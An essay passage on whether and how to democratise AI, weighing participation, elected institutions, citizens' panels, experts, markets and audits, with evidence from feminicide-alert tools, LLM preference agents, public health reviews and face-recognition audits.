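Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, defends democracy but opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich accepts that citizens are entitled to democratic control over whatever coerces them or pervades their lives, but argues that AI always works inside an institution that already has such power over them. On that view, applicants whom a housing office treats badly need a better housing office, whatever software it uses.

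Himmelreich adds that new forums would duplicate existing ones and require time, money and connections that the most marginalised people lack, which "taints the democratic process". He argues that participation can also create moral problems when the public overlooks something important, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. For example, a recruitment tool that discriminates against women could still do so after many workshops.

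Himmelreich would instead make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic. That might include clearer reasons for decisions, easier appeals and closer scrutiny by elected politicians. All citizens have an equal vote for those politicians, whereas 25 people chose the chair of the tenants' association. Some supporters of participation accept part of this argument. *Power to the People?* argues that exercises organized by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force.

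Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave much undecided. A law requiring generative AI to watermark its output, for example, would not mean voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with it. They also point out that a social network could not exist without its algorithms, so the power does not belong to the institution alone. They think effective representation of oppressed groups would probably reduce discrimination, though they admit there may be better ways to do so. They partly agree with Himmelreich about cost. They would pay participants, ask them to govern systems more than to design them, and find other ways to represent people who cannot work.

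Himmelreich's argument is strongest where a public body makes the decision, as in Raleigh, where elected councillors paused new data centres. It is much weaker for someone in Nairobi using an American company's chatbot, who can't vote for the company's directors or the US Congress. Flint also shows the risk of relying on agencies, because the department that misled the city's residents was part of an elected state government. Philosophers still disagree about democratising AI, and in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against it that they consider plausible but mistaken.

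### Everyone affected, equally

Under the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in it as an equal. The principle resembles design justice but gives nobody priority. A landlord would have one vote, the same as each tenant.

The principle that affected people should decide is hard to apply. The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. If a county refuses a data centre, for example, the company may build it in the next county, whose residents had no vote. The safe course is to include everyone any option might affect, but for a general-purpose model that could mean most of the world.

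Under the narrower all-subjected principle, only people who are forced to obey a decision get a say in it. Benefit claimants would get a say if the state made them use an AI system, but people who choose to use a chatbot would not. Within a company, the principle favours employees over the public, because employees have to follow orders. Someone who holds this view might rather put elected staff on an AI company's board than set up a panel of outsiders.

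### Lotteries, experts and customers

A citizens' panel chooses its members at random, so no one has to find the right organisation to represent the community. The organisers draw names, adjust the mix to match the population, pay the members and give them time to question witnesses before they make a recommendation. Good connections don't help anyone get a seat, and someone who would never go to a tenants' meeting might accept a paid invitation. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may be more willing to accept representatives they have elected, but a lottery is more likely to produce representatives who resemble them.

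Choosing a panel by lottery can leave out small groups. If 2 per cent of a city's residents use wheelchairs, a panel of 50 will include one wheelchair user on average and has a 36 per cent chance of including none. The organisers could reserve seats, but they would have to decide which groups deserve them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, deliberation appeals as a solution when citizens disagree radically about what is true. A panel may be less successful when people agree on the facts but want different things.

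Others would let experts decide. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a philosophical account in which an algorithm that helps decide which patients to refer is legitimate as long as it is accurate and fair. Many patients would probably agree. *The urban right to AI* would let experts make the technical choices, as in the hypothetical speech project, but not set the objectives or decide which risks are acceptable.

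Customers can also decide by choosing between products, without any meetings. People who dislike a chatbot can use another one, and a company can make a good product for the 5 per cent who would lose every vote. This works when the people affected are the customers and can switch to another product. A tenant whose landlord uses scoring software is not the software company's customer, and moving will not help if other landlords use the same product.

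### Do the practices need the theory?

Design justice rests on Collins's matrix of domination, a theory many people reject. A classical liberal may hold that justice concerns how laws treat individuals, and that differences between groups do not prove domination. A socialist may think class matters far more than race or gender.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley criticises a related premise, that there is "an authentic community of rooted, powerless, good people" who agree on what is right. Masley prefers a liberal democracy, in which rules stop any group from imposing its idea of a good life, just as they stop Christians from forcing others to go to church. The Hawaiʻi workshops support Masley's doubt that communities agree. Design justice does not require unanimity, but if a community organisation decided what a chatbot could say about religion or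 sex, members who disagreed would have reason to share Masley's worry.

Defenders can reply that the theory describes a pattern that need not be anyone's fault. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, follows Young in arguing that many people can produce such injustice just by doing their jobs. Engineers use the best data they have, hospitals adopt the product and doctors follow its suggestions. Lin cites an algorithm widely used in American hospitals that systematically gave fewer resources to Black patients. A critic could accept that finding and still want only a corrected algorithm, not a transfer of power. Lin grants that democracy may not always seem the most effective response to injustice, and warns that some ways of "democratising" AI could reinforce existing hierarchies.

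Most of the practices can be justified without the theory. Testing a speech system on every dialect is quality control. Giving advice is work, and people should be paid for it. A language association has the same right to license its recordings as a record company does. A developer that signs a contract giving tenants a veto has freely agreed to it.

Giving some affected people priority over others is harder to defend. An argument from stakes can justify it for the people with most to lose, but they may be well-paid translators whose jobs an AI system threatens. Favouring marginalised people over others with as much to lose requires the theory of domination or something like it. A voluntary network of designers can adopt that rule for itself, but a government would have to win the argument in public before imposing it on citizens who reject the theory.

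### A conflict on the night bus

In a hypothetical city of 300,000 people, the night buses have cameras with software that detects violence and calls guards, who can stop passengers. Two thousand cleaners and care workers, most of them low-paid women, travel on these buses. Their union wants to keep the system because it prevents about 20 assaults a year. Another 150 regular passengers have conditions that cause sudden movements, which the software mistakes for attacks, and guards wrongly stop them 90 times a year. A disability organisation run by these passengers wants the system switched off.

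| View | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Design justice | The union and the disability organisation together | They first ask whether conductors would do the job better than software. If they cannot agree, the network's principles do not say who wins |
| Power in proportion to stakes | Everyone affected, with votes weighted by what they could lose | It depends on how much worse an assault is than a wrongful stop |
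| All-affected principle | Passengers, drivers and guards, with one vote each | The system probably stays, because the workers far outnumber the 150 |
| Elected institutions | The transport authority, which answers to the council and the courts | Officials decide, but they must obey disability law whatever most voters want |
| Citizens' panel | Fifty residents, chosen at random | Perhaps a compromise, from a panel that probably includes none of the 150 |
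| Experts | Engineers and safety specialists | The system stays off until false alarms fall below a limit the experts set |
| Market | The bus company | The system stays if it brings in more fares than it costs, since few people in either group can afford a taxi |

If an assault counts as ten times as bad as a wrongful stop, the 20 assaults outweigh the 90 stops by 200 to 90. If it counts as three times as bad, the stops outweigh the assaults by 90 to 60. The two harms are equal when an assault counts as 4.5 times as bad, and a cleaner who has been attacked will probably choose a different number from a passenger who has been held down by guards on a full bus.

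Giving each organisation a veto would favour the disability organisation, which could switch the system off alone, while the union could not keep it on. Conductors on every night bus might satisfy both groups, but they would cost far more than the software, so the city's taxpayers would become a third affected group.

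## Does sharing control produce better systems, and at what cost?

The cleaners' union and the disability organisation could share control of the night-bus software and still end up with a system that sends guards after the wrong passengers. Supporters of partnership often treat three claims as one: that systems work better when affected people share control, that they treat people more fairly, and that communities are owed a share of control whatever the results. Trials can test the first two claims but not the third, which is Costanza-Chock's ethical reason for sharing control.

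In a convincing trial, two teams would get the same problem and budget, but only one would share decision-making with the people affected. An independent evaluator would then measure both systems' errors, overall and for each group. AI researchers have run hardly any such comparisons. The Pittsburgh food rescue study compared its algorithm with human dispatchers, not with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone.

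### An alert system for news of killings

Some of the best evidence on outcomes comes from tools for people who monitor feminicide. Official records are often poor, so activists build their own databases, largely by reading the news. Data Against Feminicide, the project that led to the annotation workshops described earlier, set out to make this work quicker and less distressing.

*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes how the team interviewed ten activist groups and designed two tools with two of them. One tool highlights names, places and dates in a news article. The other emails activists articles that a model rates as likely to report a feminicide. Researchers and activists supplied the articles used to train the model. On 74 articles not used in training, it classified 81 per cent correctly and identified 93 per cent of the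 relevant ones.

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in 2021. Each week they rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing. Four groups tracked all feminicides in an area and gave an average rating of 3.86. Of the other three, one tracked missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls (2.55), one tracked Black women killed in incidents involving police officers (2.75), and one tracked Black women killed in feminicides generally (2.83).

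A tool that activists had helped to design was least useful to the groups recording deaths that the news tends to neglect. These groups sometimes received no relevant articles and sometimes spent extra time sorting through irrelevant ones. Dogan suggests that the sample articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, and that journalists write about their deaths differently or not at all. Dogan concludes that participation cannot fully prevent such failures.

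But the partnership exposed the failure within weeks, which a single accuracy figure could not have done. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers and activists then built new datasets and models for particular groups of victims. To find police killings of women, for example, one model picks out articles about police violence and another, trained only on such articles, looks for feminicides among them. In early evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one, according to *News as Data for Activists* (Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, 2022).

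By then 26 groups were using the alerts. For one, Women Count USA, the system searched about 15,000 matching stories a day and passed on roughly 140. Its representative, Dawn Wilcox, reported finding 38 cases in one week "from sources I had never seen before!" The tools now also help groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy, according to Northeastern University's *counterdata network*.

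This is a before-and-after evaluation by the people who built the system. It shows that the tool improved after the activists' complaints, but not that sharing control was necessary. A company with good customer research might have collected the same complaints and bought better training data, though it would have had little commercial reason to do so, since the customers are volunteers with no money.

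### When participants approve of a poor match

An experiment suggests that participants' satisfaction, which many participatory projects ask about, can be a bad measure of how well a system works. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would represent their views on household energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own, and helped refine it.

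Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, and one somewhat agreed. Fell then put new questions to the participants and the agents separately. Agreement on the direction of the answers ranged from complete to almost none. People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but the agents never did. On a plan to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever a person and their agent disagreed about direction, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents' answers stressed the benefits to the grid. An energy company that consulted the agents would have overestimated public support.

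Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw their agent fail and then be corrected, so most left the interview having watched it succeed. They may also have wanted an agent they had helped make to do well. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

The study had 12 participants and no group that received agents without helping to design them, so it cannot show that participation caused the excess trust. Fell also points out that people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift, so the answers in the later survey could also change. Even so, a developer who reports that community partners are satisfied has not yet shown that the system works for them.

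### What public health has measured

Public health has a much larger body of trials. *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) pooled 131 controlled studies of programmes on subjects such as smoking, breastfeeding and diet. Community members helped choose, design or deliver each programme.

The pooled effect on health behaviour was 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme did better than about 63 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The effect on health measures such as weight or cholesterol was smaller, at 0.16. In the twenty studies that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09, which could easily be zero, but the results varied so much that this average means little.

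The review also grouped the effects on behaviour by the community's role.

| Community's role | Number of estimates | Effect on behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members delivered the programme | 38 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Members collaborated on the design | 16 | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| The community identified the need and organised itself | 17 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| Professionals consulted members about the design | 27 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
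| Other, including little involvement | 7 | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 |

These results do not follow Arnstein's ladder. Programmes delivered by community members had the largest effects, yet a neighbour who teaches a course written by a hospital may have no control over it. The differences between the rows could be due to chance, and the member-delivered programmes were smaller and probably more intensive, which may explain their larger effects. Most of the studies compared a programme with something entirely different, or with nothing. Only 13 isolated the community's part, for instance by having peers and non-peers teach the same healthy-eating material. Their average effect, 0.34, was almost the same as in the other studies.

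Other reviews disagree about whether sharing more power brings better results. *Exploring the role of community engagement* lists real power-sharing among the keys to success, but 21 of its 24 studies had positive results, which leaves only three for comparison. In *Applications of equity frameworks in theory-based health behavior interventions*, the four studies without significant results had little or no community involvement, while the 23 with significant results often had more. *Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management*, which covers randomised trials in poorer countries, found no visible link between the level of participation and the direction of the effects. I would trust the randomised trials most.

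 Their effects are better measured, although nobody assigned the level of participation itself at random.

*Community Engagement in Vaccination Promotion* shows why a comparison group matters. Vaccination rates rose by 34 percentage points after programmes began, but the difference from comparison groups was only 18 points. A before-and-after figure includes changes that would have happened without the programme. AI teams could likewise credit a year of community meetings with improvements that came from a better base model.

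These results may also apply less well to AI because a health programme tries to change what people do, so a trusted neighbour is part of the treatment. A neighbour's recommendation won't reduce a speech recogniser's errors on inland words. Another limit is that most of the 131 studies took place in the United States before 2010. The results probably apply best to whether people will use an AI system. Tenants, for example, may be more willing to try a repairs chatbot if other tenants introduce it, whether or not its answers are good.

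### Two projects out of fourteen

Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organisations and government services about their work on 14 AI projects with universities, companies and fellowship programmes. Many had expected a working tool, but only two projects reached real use.

One interviewee's organisation had measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model that estimates grassland quality. Technical support stopped after a year, when the funding ended. Another had worked with a university on a model for Indigenous languages and wanted to know how many people in the community used it. The partnership produced academic publications, but the community did not adopt the model. Companies wanted to sell their software, while their partners wanted to adapt it.

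The two tools that reached users were a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform that helps government agencies detect election misinformation. The platform used a simple linear regression, which needed no specially trained analysts. In both cases the community organisation had started the project, shared in leading it and obtained training for its staff. Two successes cannot show that this arrangement reliably works, and an organisation with a clear need and capable staff may succeed under many arrangements. Most of the failures are also weak evidence against shared control, because the community organisations had supplied data and labour while funders and technical teams set the priorities.

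Interviewees were forgiving, and several came to value what they had learned or the publicity the project brought. These partnerships might therefore have scored well on a satisfaction survey.

### The burden on partners

Participation takes time even when it goes well. The feminicide annotation project ran from December 2024 to October 2025. The 28 people who continued after the workshops labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 labelled copies in all. A commercial labelling firm could have produced that many in days. But Gao and colleagues wanted discussion more than volume, and the discussion revealed mistakes that faster labelling would have missed. One was the translation of the English example "passionate outburst" into Spanish as "crimen pasional", a phrase that has been used to excuse killers.

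Much of the work is invisible to the technical team. Lin and colleagues' interviewees obtained ethical approvals, cleaned data and wrote funding applications. One had to win over mothers who feared that a telephone health service was a scam.

Requests for advice can also add up. Suppose 12 developers each ask the same disability organisation for 30 hours of advice a year. Each request looks modest, but together they take 360 hours, more than a fifth of one employee's working year, and no developer sees the total. Serving just one city exhausted Oakland's privacy commissioners.

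Partners also bear a burden when a project stops. The feminicide alerts depended on an academic news archive that failed in late 2021, and the system delivered no content for more than three months. Bhargava and colleagues ask who should own and run such a service in the long term if it is based at a university. People who think communities are owed a share of control have as much reason as anyone to worry about these burdens, because if exercising that right is exhausting, soon only those with time to spare will do it.

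### "Design by committee"

In *Directions for Future Work*, the closing chapter of *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock recommends delegation and argues that committees can also do excellent work, citing the internet, with results that depend on how a committee decides. The body that sets standards for the web recommends groups of ten to fifteen, with a small, active core and comments from a wider mailing list. Many designers expect shared control to produce slow, dull work. Software developers use "design by committee" as shorthand for clumsy products that miss the point, and some documentary directors feel that answering to a community crushes creativity.

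Delegation addresses much of the complaint, but the internet is a weak example because the people who reached consensus on its standards were largely engineers. It is evidence that experts can design well with each other, but not that they can do so with tenants. Costanza-Chock also concedes that having many people make every decision may be much slower and may produce mediocre results.

A related complaint is that a design meant to suit everybody won't delight anyone. Costanza-Chock replies with the example of a small house in Uruguay whose sleeping loft could be reached only by a steep ladder. Under design justice, the house could keep its loft, which uses the space well and pleases people who can climb. But it might need a wider front door without the six-inch raised lip, so that a relative in a wheelchair could at least come in. Costanza-Chock compares the approach to a prism that produces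 many designs for particular groups, rather than a funnel that leaves one design for all.

The feminicide alerts support this reply, since specialised models helped where a general one had failed, but the health trials do not. In those trials, programmes aimed at particular groups had an average effect of 0.32, compared with 0.43 for those aimed at everyone, though the difference could be due to chance. Some systems also cannot come in several versions. The night-bus software either calls the guards or it doesn't, and a city cannot give each passenger a different threshold.

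Each of the 12 people in Fell's experiment shaped an agent separately, without having to compromise with a committee, but the agents' answers were still much more alike than the people's. Fell attributes this to the training of the underlying language model. Products built separately for different communities may therefore resemble one another if they share a base model.

### Audits without partners

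Outside researchers have improved AI products without any partnership. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female. They sent the companies the results that December and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the groups Microsoft served best and worst had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5.

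Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent. These companies are something close to a comparison group, which the participatory projects lack. They don't prove that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody had measured them in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. But the audited companies improved most for the group on which the audit had found them weakest, and naming several competitors at once gave each a reason not to be the last to respond.

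Companies may fix only the faults that auditors publish. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of such audits, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest performance gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. Auditors also need access to the product and a fault they can measure. They could test a commercial face-analysis service because any developer could use it, but a landlord's tenant-scoring software may be closed to outsiders.

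When a product already on sale has a measurable error, an audit seems the better choice. It requires less of the affected community, and the evidence that it changes products is stronger. It is much less useful to people who object to the product itself, as the residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers did.
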